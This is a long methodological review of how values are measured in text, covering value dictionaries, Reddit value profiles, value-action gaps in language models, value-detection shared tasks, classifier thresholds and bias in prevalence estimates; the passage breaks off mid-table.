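People can also mention, appeal to, hold or act on a value without doing the others. A supermarket that advertises jam as a grandmother's recipe appeals to tradition, even if nobody at the company cares about tradition. Someone who values tradition deeply may go to church every Sunday and never write about it, while someone else may go only to please his parents.

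Researchers use word counts to find mentions of a value, annotators to look for appeals to it, and questionnaires to ask people which values they hold. Only records of behaviour show what people do.

### Comparing texts with questionnaires

In *Values in Words*, Boyd, Wilson and colleagues (2015) asked 767 people to write for at least six minutes about the values that guide their lives, and for at least six more about what they had done in the past week. The participants also rated the 57 items of the Schwartz Value Survey. Software then grouped words that tended to occur in the same essays, producing 16 themes for the values essays and 27 for the behaviour essays.

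People who wrote more about religion scored higher on tradition and lower on self-direction in the survey. But most links between themes and survey scores were weak, with correlations of 0.1 to 0.2, meaning that one accounted for about 1% to 4% of the variation in the other.

Words about work made up 4.8% of one participant's essay, compared with an average of 1.1%, yet the survey put achievement almost exactly at the middle of that person's values. Boyd and colleagues think the survey missed something. But the participant describes hard work as a way to live "a healthy and normal life", so the essay may not appeal to achievement at all.

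The 16 themes in the values essays correlated with 14 of the 27 behaviour themes, while the survey's ten values correlated with only six. Boyd and colleagues conclude that people's own words predict behaviour better than a questionnaire. But they measured behaviour with another essay by the same people. Someone who writes about family in one essay will probably do so in the other, whatever they did that week. The 16 themes also had more chances to match a behaviour than the ten values did.

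Ponizovskiy, Ardag and colleagues (2020), in *Development and validation of the Personal Values Dictionary*, assigned 1,068 words to Schwartz's ten original values. They assumed that people refer more often, positively or negatively, to the values they consider important, so "dangerous" and "safe" both count towards security. The dictionary counts mentions of a value and treats them as a sign that the author holds it.

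For seven of the ten values, the word counts correlated with the authors' questionnaire scores at about 0.1 to 0.4, so they can tell us little about any individual. Suppose a researcher picks two authors at random and guesses that the one who uses more words for a value also rates it higher. If both measures follow a normal distribution, the guess will be right about 53% of the time with a correlation of 0.1 and 63% with a correlation of 0.4, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

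The correlations are low partly because word counts are unstable. Ponizovskiy and colleagues compared the posts of 1,235 bloggers in 2003 and 2004. After they adjusted for how often each person used value words in general, the two years' scores correlated at only 0.32 on average. If the changes were all noise, the highest correlation such a score could have with even a perfect measure of people's values would be about √0.32 ≈ 0.57. The low correlations therefore don't show that people mostly write about values they don't hold.

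### Value profiles from Reddit

If people's comments reveal their values, those comments might also help predict who will disagree. *Do Differences in Values Influence Disagreements in Online Discussions?* (van der Meer, Jonker and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 11.4 million comments by about 19,000 Reddit users. The researchers trained a classifier on ValueNet and Webis-ArgValues-22, then used it to build a profile of how often each user expressed each of ten values. They expected pairs of users who disagreed in a discussion to have less similar profiles than pairs who agreed.

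The researchers ran 100 tests, using five political forums, four measures of similarity and five minimum numbers of value mentions per user. Most favoured the hypothesis that there was no difference. Only six produced a Bayes factor above 3, which means the data were more than three times as probable if disagreeing pairs had less similar profiles than if there was no difference. Five of the six came from discussions of Black Lives Matter. Epstein and colleagues summarise the study as finding that dissimilar values are associated with disagreement, but only a small minority of the tests found this.

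van der Meer and colleagues also had 26 people complete a values questionnaire and say whether they agreed with 22 posts. Comparing their answers with the estimated profiles of the posts' authors was mostly inconclusive.

The profiles may be poor measures of what people value. Stimulation was one of the two most common values in all five groups of users. This is surprising because the users were chosen for discussing subjects such as Brexit and climate change, and the classifier may have been detecting something other than stimulation. It also recorded only whether a value was present, so a priest who defends tradition and an atheist who attacks it could have identical profiles.

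In *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities*, Borenstein, Arora and colleagues (2024) tried to solve the second problem by adding a stance classifier to one that detects whether a post is relevant to a value. They applied both to 11,616 Reddit communities. To check the relevance classifier, they had three annotators rank posts by relevance to a value. The classifier's ranking correlated with the annotators' average ranking at 0.51, while the annotators' rankings correlated with one another at 0.63. The stance classifier had an F1 of 0.72, measured against labels from two annotators whose kappa was 0.47 before they discussed their disagreements.

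According to the classifiers, the religion, atheism and monarchist communities all express tradition often and have a negative stance towards it, though monarchists seem unlikely to oppose tradition. This may be because the stance classifier was trained on ValueNet, whose labels record whether a scenario helps or hinders a value. If a monarchist complains that nobody respects the crown any more, the complaint describes tradition as hindered (or "constrained", in the terms of ValuesML), even though the writer values it. A negative score may therefore reflect a text's description of a value as hindered rather than the writer's opposition to it.

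Borenstein and colleagues also compared Reddit communities with surveys. Across the 50 US states, the frequency of tradition in a state's community correlated with the state's conservatism (0.55) and religiosity (0.63). But when they compared all ten values across 32 countries, the average correlation with questionnaire results was −0.03. They suggest that Reddit users differ from survey respondents and that people behave differently online. The US correlations are also based on how often tradition comes up, not on the stance people take. In a religious state, even people who never go to church may have more reason to write about tradition.

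### Do language models act on the values they state?

Psychologists call the difference between people's stated values and their behaviour the value-action gap. Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, looked for a similar gap in language models. They combined 12 countries, 11 topics and 56 values to make 7,392 cases, such as "social power" in the context of work in India. Each case had two generated descriptions of actions, one expressing the value and one rejecting it. The models rated their agreement with the value and, in a separate task, chose between the two actions.

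Shen and colleagues report an "alignment rate" ranging from 0.18 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini, but the models' statements and choices conflicted in only 14% to 19% of cases. The alignment rate is an F1 score for the rarer answer, rejecting the value, so it can be low even when most statements and choices agree. A model that always chose the action expressing the value would have an F1 of zero, even though its choices matched every value it had endorsed. Similarly, in 1,385 of its 1,421 conflicts, GPT-3.5-turbo rejected a value and then chose the action that expressed it.

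Some conflicts may come from the descriptions. In the Indian example, a model rejected social power but chose to make decisions for a team, delegate tasks and enforce deadlines, all things a competent manager does. People from the relevant cultures reviewed 90 descriptions and judged 88% correct, so poor descriptions could account for much of a conflict rate of 14% to 19%.

*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) replaced the fixed choices with 4,941 requests for advice. For each request, a model first labelled each of Schwartz's ten values as one its advice should encourage, discourage or be neutral towards. It then wrote advice in two separate tasks, once directly and once after four steps of reasoning.

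An automatic judge called ValueJudge compared the advice with the stated values. It used GPT-4.1-mini to find values in the advice and GPT-4.1 to classify the advice as favouring or opposing them. Under its instructions, a value counts as present only if removing it would change the recommendation, so a mention alone is not enough. For example, if a reply acknowledges someone's worries about safety but mainly recommends honesty with their family, ValueJudge should not label the reply with the value of security.

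Two people labeled 240 texts for both presence and stance, and their agreement with each other had a kappa of 0.81. ValueJudge's agreement with human labels was lower, at about 0.62. The paper inconsistently gives the human agreement on presence alone as both 0.75 and 0.81, and the number of texts behind the 0.62 as both 240 and 160.

On the full set of requests, GPT-4o had an alignment score of 0.451 when it gave advice directly and 0.422 when it reasoned first. The score is a macro-F1 over the three possible stances. Rakshit and colleagues also compared four models on the same 500 requests, for which random answers would have scored about 0.30:

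| Model | Direct advice | Advice after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.442 | 0.399 |

"Pseudo-deliberation" is reasoning that appears principled but doesn't lead to matching advice. GPT-4o, for example, often mentioned stimulation, power and achievement in its reasoning but left them out of its advice.

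The scores probably overstate the gap, however. A model advising someone on whether to leave a secure job and start a company might reasonably say that both security and self-direction deserve encouragement, but it can't recommend both staying and leaving. If it recommends staying, the score may count self-direction as a value that the model stated but failed to act on. ValueJudge is also instructed to leave out a value when it is unsure, and the score treats missing values as neutral, so a value that the judge overlooks can look like one that the model abandoned. The comparison between direct and reasoned advice is less vulnerable to these problems, because the same judge scored both.

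Newer models have overtaken those in both studies, but the same measurement problems would arise with any model. The "action" was a choice between two descriptions in one study and a piece of advice in the other, and neither is conduct in the ordinary sense.

### What this means for a steered model

Rakshit and colleagues also tried to close the gap with a system that compared GPT-4o's advice with its stated values and rewrote the advice to fit. After two rounds of rewriting, the alignment score rose from 0.451 to 0.577. The rewriting and the final scoring used the same method to detect values, so some of the gain may reflect that method's biases. But in blind comparisons, people also preferred the rewritten advice about two-thirds of the time, excluding ties. The rewriting made the text express the stated values better without changing GPT-4o.

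A rise in value words after steering is likewise evidence of expression, as are the higher classifier scores that Abbo and Belpaeme's steering prompt produced. Neither shows that the model's priorities changed, because a speechwriter could follow the same prompt without changing their own.

More ambitious claims need other evidence. A tester who has steered a travel assistant towards "universalism: nature" might look for the following:

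| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The assistant mentions nature more | Words such as "environment" become more frequent |
| It appeals to nature more | It gives protecting nature as a reason for its suggestions |
| It gives nature a higher priority | It recommends greener trips over cheaper or more comfortable ones, including when the user hasn't raised the subject |
| It acts on the value | When it makes the booking itself, it chooses the train over a cheaper flight that the user would also accept |

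Testing priorities in this way doesn't require a theory of whether models have beliefs. Shen and colleagues use "values" and "actions" as terms for what they measure, not as claims that models resemble people. For a model, "holding" a value can mean ranking it consistently across many different choices. A questionnaire alone wouldn't establish this, since a model's answers may not match its choices.

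### When expression is enough

For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether the author holds the value. Epstein and colleagues want to measure the values that social media feeds expose people to, and a post can affect its readers even if its author is insincere. They collected posts from the accounts people follow and from the feed that X's algorithm selects. Comparing the two could show whether the algorithm amplifies certain values, even if nobody knows what the authors believe. Similarly, a company that uses a language model only to draft advertisements doesn't need to know whether the model holds the values it expresses, because the company uses only the text.

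It can also matter when a text expresses different values from its author's. Epstein and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Shahid, Zhang and Vashistha in which language models rewrote constructive comments on homophobic and Islamophobic threads. Human annotators found that the rewritten comments expressed conservation values less, and benevolence and universalism more. A moderator who cares only about what readers see might welcome the change, but a commenter who wanted to defend tolerance by appealing to tradition could reasonably object.

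## How well do trained classifiers find values?

Classifiers have become much better at finding values in arguments since 2022, but they still do poorly on single sentences from news articles and party manifestos. In 2022, Kiesel and colleagues' BERT had a macro-F1 of only 0.34 on the 20 value categories. *EAVIT* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reached 0.66 on the same dataset. The best score on single sentences in the 2024 shared task was 0.39.

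### The 2023 competition

In 2023, 39 teams competed in a shared task to find the 20 value categories in the arguments of Touché23-ValueEval, all training and testing their systems on the same data. The best team scored 0.56, a newly trained BERT scored 0.42, and always answering yes scored 0.26.

The winning team, code-named Adam Smith, averaged the predictions of 12 models. It trained both DeBERTa and RoBERTa, two improved successors of BERT, on each of three divisions of the data, once to minimise the training loss and once to maximise F1. The team counted a value as present if its average probability exceeded a single threshold tuned on separate data.

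Averaging helps because the chance errors of different models partly cancel out. But the team later found that three of its 12 models, the DeBERTa models trained to maximise F1, scored slightly higher without the other nine. The second-placed team used one large DeBERTa model, whose score rose from 0.53 to 0.55 when the team added just 100 Chinese arguments to its training data.

Kiesel and colleagues then tested whether voting across teams would do better still. They took the best run from each of the top five teams and varied how many had to find a value before it counted. Recall fell from 74% when one vote was enough to 44% when all five had to agree. Precision rose by about as much, so F1 hardly changed, and no voting rule beat the winner on the main test set.

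Voting removes errors only if the models make different ones. Nearly all the teams had trained similar models on the same labels, so those models probably made many of the same mistakes. The winner had already removed some of its chance errors by averaging.

### Unfamiliar texts

The organisers also tested the systems on two kinds of text absent from the training data. The best score was 0.40 on the Nahj al-Balagha, a collection of Islamic religious texts, and 0.34 on arguments from *The New York Times*.

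Scores dropped partly because labels are rarer in the newspaper and religious texts. About nine in ten arguments in the main dataset have more than one category, compared with 41% from the newspaper and 33% from the religious texts. Answering yes for every category therefore scored only 0.15 on the newspaper arguments and 0.13 on the religious ones. The best systems still scored two to three times as high, about the same ratio as on the main test set.

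The newspaper score is also unreliable because it is based on 80 arguments, only one or two of which express interpersonal conformity. Three teams scored a perfect 1.00 on that value, including the team with the best overall score, while Adam Smith scored zero. This difference accounts for about 0.05 of the 0.07 gap between the best team's overall score (0.34) and Adam Smith's (0.27).

### From arguments to sentences

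The 2024 task used Schwartz's nineteen values and the sentences of ValuesML. Nine teams took part, and Kiesel and colleagues added several systems for comparison.

| System | Language of the texts | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Winner, a large multilingual model | Original languages | 0.39 |
| Second-placed team, an ensemble | Original languages | 0.35 |
| Best teams that used only translations | English | 0.28 |
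| GPT-4o without training examples | English | 0.25 |
| BERT | English | 0.24 |
| Winner of the 2023 task, not retrained | English | 0.20 |
| Random answers | English | 0.06 |

The winning team gave its model the target sentence, the two sentences before it, and labels for the values those two sentences expressed. The team used the reference labels during training and the model's own predictions during testing. It also set a separate threshold for each value.

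The top two teams both used the original languages, which may have helped because translation can lose some appeals to values. It may also have helped because the Hebrew annotators marked values far more often than annotators working in the other languages. A model given the original Hebrew can learn to assign more labels to it, which raises the model's score without making it better at detecting values.

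The original languages may also matter less than the table suggests. Touché's leaderboard includes runs in which the winning team scored 0.37 with RoBERTa and DeBERTa, the models it used on the English translations. If those runs used translations, most of the winner's lead came from something other than the original languages, such as the previous sentences or larger models.

In a second subtask, systems had to decide whether a sentence presents a value as attained or constrained. The best system scored 0.83, against 0.52 for random answers. This subtask is much easier than finding the value, because the organisers scored only values that were in the reference labels. Values are also more often attained than constrained, so a system can do fairly well by defaulting to "attained". The GPT-4o entry scored 0.70, although its team did not attempt this subtask.

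### Why 0.39 isn't simply worse than 0.56

Values being rarer in the 2024 data could alone explain the fall in F1 from 0.56 in 2023 to 0.39 in 2024, so the fall doesn't show that systems got worse. The average category applied to about 15% of the 2023 test arguments, while the average value appears in only about 3% of the 2024 sentences. A detector that finds 60% of the texts that express a value and wrongly flags 5% of the others would have an F1 of 0.64 if 15% of the texts express the value, but only 0.37 if 3% do.

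The tasks also differed in their annotators, boundary rules and lists of values, which helps explain why the 2023 winner scored only 0.20 on the new sentences, below a BERT model trained on them. The 2023 winner was trained on labels for any value that might justify an argument, while the new labels mostly recorded one dominant value. Kiesel and colleagues conclude that value detectors aren't yet robust across genres, but the low score partly reflects this difference in labeling.

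Even the formula for the overall score can vary. In 2023, the organisers averaged precision and recall over the categories, then took the harmonic mean of the two averages. The result is never lower than the average of the F1 scores and is often higher. The organisers probably used the same formula in 2024, because the winner's reported overall score is 0.39 but its nineteen F1 scores average 0.36. Later studies usually average the F1 scores, so 0.36 is the fairer figure to compare with their results.

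### Why are some values easier to find?

The winning run scored 0.63 on "universalism: nature" and 0 on "humility". The table compares it with the GPT-4o entry, which had the value descriptions but no training examples.

| Value | Test sentences with the value | Winner's F1 | GPT-4o's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| universalism: nature | 293 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| conformity: rules | 911 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| power: resources | 805 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
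| security: societal | 1,151 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| tradition | 196 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| benevolence: dependability | 288 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| self-direction: action | 512 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| conformity: interpersonal | 195 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| self-direction: thought | 171 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| humility | 30 | 0.00 | 0.15 |

Rarity explains part of the spread in scores. Across the nineteen values, the rank correlation between a value's frequency and the winner's F1 is about 0.67. Humility is the clearest case, with only about 100 examples among the 44,758 training sentences. The second-placed team left humility out of its training, so its score on that value was bound to be zero. GPT-4o did better on humility without any examples, which suggests that the trained models had too few to learn from.

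But similarly rare values can have very different scores. Tradition and interpersonal conformity appear in 196 and 195 test sentences, yet the winner scored 0.46 on one and 0.24 on the other. Nature is about as rare as dependability, but its score is nearly twice as high.

Vocabulary may account for these differences. Sentences about nature often mention pollution or animals, and sentences about tradition may mention festivals or religion, but sentences about avoiding offence have no such typical words. GPT-4o's scores fit this explanation, since it did well on nature and tradition without having seen the annotators' labels.

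If a sentence's own words reveal the value, the surrounding text should add little. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, trained one model on single sentences and another on sentences with the surrounding document. Adding the document raised F1 by only 0.02 for nature, but by 0.10 for hedonism and 0.09 for face. However, it also raised F1 by 0.09 for tradition, so detecting tradition can't depend only on obvious words. It didn't improve F1 for self-direction: thought, so the low score for that value must have a cause other than missing context.

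**Vagueness** is a less convincing explanation. If interpersonal conformity were too vague to detect, systems should have failed on it in both years, but the 2023 winner scored 0.61 on it, although only about 4% of the test arguments expressed it. The same system scored 0.59 on self-direction: thought. Annotators in that project answered narrower questions, such as whether an argument appealed to being polite or being creative, which may have made the labels more consistent. The arguments also came from a limited number of debates, so a rare value may have appeared mostly in a few debates and in similar words.

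The rules for when a value counts as present can matter more than the basic idea of the value. GPT-4o scored only 0.09 on Power: resources, against the winner's 0.49, even though the value sounds concrete. Under Touché's rules, a mention of budgets, costs or growth counts only if it is an essential part of the sentence and an important part of the decision. GPT-4o had only a description, while a trained model can learn from thousands of examples how annotators applied that rule.

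**Annotator disagreement** is harder to test because Kiesel and colleagues report agreement for each language, not for each value. It probably affected interpersonal conformity, since the Greek team used this label far more often than any other team. If the teams applied the label differently, a model would learn from contradictory examples. This would most hurt models that have no information about which team labeled a text, such as models given only translations, which scored at most 0.09 on this value.

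### Can theory or better thresholds help?

Researchers have tried to improve detection by first identifying which of Schwartz's value groups a sentence expresses. *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?* tested hard gating, which rules out every value outside the detected groups, and found no reliable improvement. For the eleven values in the "growth" group, the best gated system scored 0.271, compared with 0.286 for the best single ungated model. The gate can remove false labels, but it can't recover values the classifier missed, and it adds its own mistakes.

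The study also shows that validation scores can overstate the benefit of gating. One score rose from 0.58 to 0.77 when a gate first removed sentences with no apparent value, but the higher score covered only the sentences that passed the gate, which excluded many of the hardest negatives. On the full test set, the score was again 0.58.

Using Schwartz's circle of values in training hasn't helped much either. *Beyond Independent Labels* reports a macro-F1 of 0.293 for ordinary training and 0.296 for GeoLoss, its distance-based training penalty. GeoLoss scored 0.295 with the values in random order, so the tiny gain didn't depend on Schwartz's order. GeoSmooth, the paper's other training method, scored only 0.165.

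The same paper also used the circle after training. It chose each sentence's labels together, making neighbouring values more likely to be paired and opposite values less likely. Macro-F1 stayed at 0.294, and the share of false labels on the opposite side of the circle fell only from 50.9% to 50.7%.

Changing the decision threshold, the probability above which a value counts as present, is simpler and often works better. A threshold of 0.5 is usually too high for F1. To see why, write F1 as

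F1 = 2 × correct labels / (predicted labels + reference labels)

Adding a label that has probability *p* of being correct adds 2*p* on average to the numerator of F1 and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 if *p* is more than half the current F1. A system with an F1 of 0.36 should accept labels with a probability above 0.18, provided its probabilities are accurate.

The gating study also gave each label its own threshold, choosing the one with the highest recall on validation data among those that kept precision at 0.40 or more. This beat a fixed threshold of 0.5 in every group of values where the researchers tested the difference. For detecting personal and social focus, tuning the original model's thresholds raised its score only from 0.41 to 0.43. The study's most striking example, a rise from 0.41 to 0.57 on the same task, overstates the effect of tuning because the models that scored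 0.57 also received extra information, such as word lists and the names of people and places. For openness and conservation, tuning lowered the original model's score from 0.42 to 0.38, probably because openness was too rare for the thresholds to transfer well to new text.

Small ensembles helped more reliably. Averaging several models raised the score for the growth values from 0.286 to 0.303. But the researchers trained each model only once, and they advise caution about differences of one or two hundredths.

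### More context and larger models

In their study of context, Yeste and Rosso varied the amount of text, the size of the model and whether it received extra guidance about values. The guidance came from 58 short passages with definitions, annotation advice and contrasts between similar values. For each input, software retrieved the two passages that seemed most relevant.

| Model | Sentence only | Whole document | Whole document and guidance |
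|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa base, trained | 0.260 | 0.285 | 0.314 |
| DeBERTa large, trained | 0.242 | 0.280 | 0.294 |
| Gemma 3 12B, untrained | 0.198 | 0.181 | 0.202 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, untrained | 0.215 | 0.171 | 0.194 |
| Mistral Large 123B, untrained | 0.208 | 0.202 | 0.220 |

"Untrained" models received instructions but no labeled examples. The trained models could learn which parts of a document mattered, while the surrounding text seems to have hurt the untrained models' performance. The larger DeBERTa model did worse than the smaller one in every condition.

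To find out why guidance helped, the researchers replaced the relevant passages with random ones from the same collection. For DeBERTa base, random passages produced nearly all of the gain, raising the score from 0.285 to 0.311. The gain seems to have come from training with descriptions of the values, whether or not they were relevant to the sentence. For Gemma, only relevant passages helped reliably.

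None of these systems matches the 2024 winner's average of 0.36. Yeste and Rosso were trying to isolate the effect of each choice, not to build the strongest system. Newer language models have since outperformed the ones they tested, so their results don't show how well a current model would do, particularly with labeled examples.

### Combining two models

There has been more progress on arguments. EAVIT, a system by Zhu and colleagues, scored 0.69 on the 2023 test set, compared with 0.56 for that year's winner. It works in two steps, each using a different model.

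The first is Llama 2 13B, an open model that the researchers trained on the labeled arguments. GPT-4o-mini wrote a short explanation for each correct label, and Llama learned to produce the explanation along with the label. GPT-4o-mini also wrote about 8,000 more training examples, many of them for rare values.

Llama then labels each new argument five times. The system accepts values that appear in more than 80% of the answers and normally rejects those that appear in fewer than 20%. It sends the uncertain ones, about three per argument, to GPT-4o with their definitions. Including only these definitions, rather than all 20, shortens GPT-4o's input by about four-fifths.

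Llama scored 0.57 without the second step, and GPT-4o scored between 0.52 and 0.58 when it did the whole task alone. The combination seems to work because Llama has learned the annotators' habits and GPT-4o is better at judging a few difficult cases. The test labels became public in 2023, so GPT-4o's training data might include some of them, but its modest score on the whole task suggests that it hadn't memorised many.

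### How high could the scores go?

Even a perfect classifier would have an F1 below 1.00 if the reference labels contained errors. Suppose the labels miss 20% of the sentences that express a value and wrongly include 1% of the others. If 100 of 1,000 sentences express the value, the labels include 80 of those and nine of the other 900. A classifier that finds exactly the 100 correct sentences would then have an F1 of 0.85.

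If only ten of the 1,000 sentences express the value, the reference labels include eight of them and about ten sentences that don't express it. The perfect classifier's F1 then falls to 0.57, even though the annotators were just as careful. A low score on a rare value may therefore reflect errors in the labels as much as errors by the classifier.

The actual limit is hard to calculate for ValuesML. Its alpha measures agreement between annotators before curation, so it doesn't show how often the final labels are wrong or how many appeals both annotators missed.

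Yeste and Rosso point out that secondary values are under-annotated by design, so some apparent errors in the labels also result from the annotation rules. But a classifier can learn to leave out secondary values, or to imitate the habits of a particular language team. Consistent errors like these don't limit its score, and by copying them it could even score higher than a classifier that identified every value correctly.

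The limit also depends on how much of the document the system receives. Some labels depend on earlier sentences, so some errors that look like noise in a single sentence become predictable from the whole document.

A plateau in the scores isn't good evidence either that the labels leave little room for improvement. In 2023, the top teams scored between 0.53 and 0.56 and voting didn't help, but two years later EAVIT reached 0.69 on the same test set. A more direct check would be to have a second group of annotators and curators label the test sentences independently. The F1 between the two sets of labels would show how well a careful human team does by the same measure, though a classifier that had learned the first group's habits could still score higher.

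## Can an imperfect classifier measure how much two groups of texts differ?

To find out whether party manifestos appeal to security more often than newspapers do, a political scientist doesn't need a correct label for every sentence. If a classifier misses 50 sentences that express the value and wrongly flags 50 others, its count is still right.

A more accurate classifier can even give a worse count. Suppose 100 of 1,000 sentences express the value. A classifier with 50 misses and 50 false labels makes 100 mistakes but still gives the correct count of 100. A classifier with 50 misses and 10 false labels makes only 60 mistakes, but its count is 60.

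Political scientists identified this problem well before anyone tried to detect values automatically. *A Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science* (Hopkins and King, 2010) warned that a method can classify a high percentage of documents correctly and still give a hugely biased estimate of the share in each category. It proposed estimating the shares directly. *An Improved Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science* (Jerzak, King and Strezhnev, 2022) adds that the bias can grow while accuracy rises, as it does in the example.

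Yeste and Rosso ran this kind of check on a value classifier. Their main system averages the probabilities of three DeBERTa models and is about as good as the best 2024 shared-task systems that worked from English translations. They used it to count Schwartz's nineteen values in 14,569 held-out sentences from 466 news articles and 56 manifestos in ValuesML, then compared the counts with the expert labels.

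### How the threshold changes the count

The table shows how four ways of setting the classifier's decision threshold changed the number of value mentions, where a mention is one value in one sentence.

| Threshold | Value mentions found | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Default, 0.5 | 39% too few | 0.284 |
| One threshold, tuned for macro-F1 | 28% too many | 0.335 |
| One per value, tuned for F1 | 30% too many | 0.338 |
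| One per value, matched to prevalence | 1% too many | 0.336 |

The last three rows have almost the same macro-F1, so a researcher choosing among them by benchmark score would have no reason to prefer the one with the accurate count.

The default threshold finds too few mentions because most values are rare, and a classifier is seldom more than 50% sure that a rare value is present. Tuning the threshold for F1 finds too many. F1 ignores sentences that the classifier correctly leaves unlabeled, so labeling a rare value generously can raise the score. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, derived the rule mentioned earlier, that the best threshold for F1 is half the best achievable F1 if the probabilities are accurate. If the best F1 is 0.335, the threshold is about 0.17.

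Suppose 100 sentences each have a 0.20 probability of expressing a value. About 20 of them express it, but a classifier with a threshold of 0.17 labels all 100, overcounting by about 80. With a threshold of 0.5, it labels none and undercounts by about 20. Lipton and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a classifier with no information maximizes its F1 by labeling every text.

Yeste and Rosso's tuned threshold was a little higher, between 0.23 and 0.29 depending on the training run, because the classifier's raw probabilities were too high in that range. Only 18% to 20% of the sentences with those probabilities expressed the value, which is close to what the rule predicts.

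To match prevalence, the researchers used a separate set of annotated documents, the validation set. If annotators found a value in 6% of its sentences, the researchers set the probability threshold so that the classifier also labeled 6% of them. The classifier then wrongly labels as many sentences as it misses, so the errors cancel out in the total count. The threshold stays fixed for new texts, so a collection that appeals to the value more often still gets more labels. Thresholds based on only 50 annotated documents typically gave a total within 4.4% of the correct one.

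Researchers can also average the probabilities instead of applying a threshold, so that 100 sentences with a probability of 0.20 add 20 to the count. With the classifier's raw probabilities, this method overcounted by 14%, even though they looked accurate by the usual measure, the average gap between predicted and observed rates, which was 0.012. Each value appears in only about 3% of sentences on average, so an excess of 0.4 percentage points is enough to cause that error. Platt scaling, a simple recalibration, adjusts the probabilities so that about 30% of the sentences given a probability of 0.3 express the value. After this step, the total was right.

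These successes are less impressive than they look, because the test documents closely resembled the validation documents. Assuming that each value was as common in the test set as in the validation set, without using a classifier, gave an average error of 0.27 percentage points per value, compared with 0.21 for prevalence-matched counts. When the researchers used the same thresholds to count mentions in one language at a time, the totals were off by 16.5% on average and by up to 45%.

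### Why differences shrink

A method can correctly estimate a value's prevalence in two groups of texts combined and still misestimate the contrast, which is the difference in prevalence between the groups.

Forman (2005), in *Counting Positives Accurately Despite Inaccurate Classification*, worked out how a classifier's errors affect its counts. Forman, a researcher at Hewlett-Packard, was interested in tasks such as tracking how many news articles each month are about terrorism. Let π be the true prevalence, TPR the share of texts with the value that the classifier finds, and FPR the share of texts without the value that it wrongly flags. The classifier then labels this share of all texts:

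measured prevalence = TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π) = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × π

If the error rates are the same in both groups, subtracting one group's measured prevalence from the other's removes the first FPR, which leaves

measured contrast = (TPR − FPR) × true contrast

Yeste and Rosso illustrate this with a value that appears in 14% of manifesto sentences and 6% of news sentences. Their imaginary classifier has a TPR of 0.50 and an FPR of 0.05, like the detector in the earlier scoring example.

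| | Manifestos | News | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| True prevalence | 14% | 6% | 8 points |
| Correct labels | 7.0% | 3.0% | 4.0 points |
| False labels | 4.3% | 4.7% | −0.4 points |
| Measured prevalence | 11.3% | 7.7% | 3.6 points |

The classifier finds only half of the sentences with the value, which cuts the contrast between the two groups from 8 points to 4. It also makes more false labels in news, which has more sentences without the value, and this reduces the contrast further, to 3.6 points. Statisticians call this shrinkage attenuation. The average over the two groups is still nearly right, at 9.5% instead of 10%.

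A threshold that gives the right count at one prevalence gives the wrong count at others. Suppose a classifier finds half of the sentences with the value, and its threshold is set so that misses and false labels are equal in number when the prevalence is 6%. Its false positive rate must then be about 3.2%. Where the value appears in 14% of sentences, the classifier labels 9.7% as having it, and where the value appears in 2%, it labels 4.1%. Forman considered it "ill-conceived" to balance the two kinds of error during training because the balance depends on how common the category is in the new texts.

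He also showed that a high F1 does little to prevent biased estimates. One of his classifiers had an F1 of nearly 0.90 on test data in which half the texts were positive. As he varied that share, the classifier overestimated it when positives were rare and underestimated it when they were common.

Averaging calibrated probabilities can shrink contrasts too. Suppose 10% of the sentences in the example come from manifestos, so the value appears in 6.8% of all sentences. A classifier that gave every sentence a probability of 0.068 would be perfectly calibrated and get the total right, but its averages for manifestos and news would be the same. Real classifiers do better, but they still underestimate a contrast if manifestos express a value more often in ways the classifier can't recognise from a single sentence.

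### Forman's correction and its critics

If the error rates are known, a researcher can reverse Forman's formula:

adjusted prevalence = (measured prevalence − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the example, (11.3 − 5) / 0.45 gives 14% for manifestos, and (7.7 − 5) / 0.45 gives 6% for news. The difference is again 8 points. Forman estimated the two error rates from labeled training texts and assumed they would be the same in the new texts.

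Card and Smith (2018), in *The Importance of Calibration for Estimating Proportions from Annotations*, argued that this assumption often fails for labels that annotators assign. An author influences a text's wording, so texts by one author may look much the same in two collections, even if the author wrote more of one than of the other. Annotators, however, assign a label such as "frames the issue in moral terms" after reading the finished text. The texts that deserve this label can differ greatly between two collections, as can the texts that don't, so a classifier may make errors at different rates in each. Card and Smith think it more reasonable to assume that annotators would label the same text in the same way wherever it appeared.

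The researchers tested several methods on news articles labeled for framing and on Amazon reviews that readers had rated as helpful or unhelpful. Each method learned from earlier texts and estimated the proportions in later ones. Averages from a classifier tuned for calibration had the lowest error, while adjusted counts did worse on average than plain counts. But adjusted counts did much better than the alternatives on tweets labeled by their emoticons, after the researchers removed some tweets to create a large change in the proportions. Removing tweets changes how common each label is without changing what the texts with that label look like, as the formula assumes.

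Value labels are also readers' judgements, so Card and Smith's results support using calibrated averages for them. But Card and Smith measured each method's error on one collection at a time, and a study of values usually compares at least two.

### Manifestos against news

In the expert labels, nine of the nineteen differences between manifestos and news are statistically significant. The largest is for universalism: concern, which is more common in manifestos by 10.2 points. Societal security and universalism: nature are each more common in manifestos by 6.1 points, stimulation by 4.8 and power: resources by 4.6. Four other values, such as personal security, are more common in news, by at most 1.8 points. As noted earlier, differences between the annotation teams don't explain this pattern.

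Yeste and Rosso fitted a line through all the contrasts and used its slope to measure how much each method shrank or inflated them. A slope of 1 means contrasts keep their size on average, and a slope of 0.6 means a 10-point difference looks like 6 points.

| Method | Slope, manifestos against news | Slope, pairs of languages |
|---|---|---|
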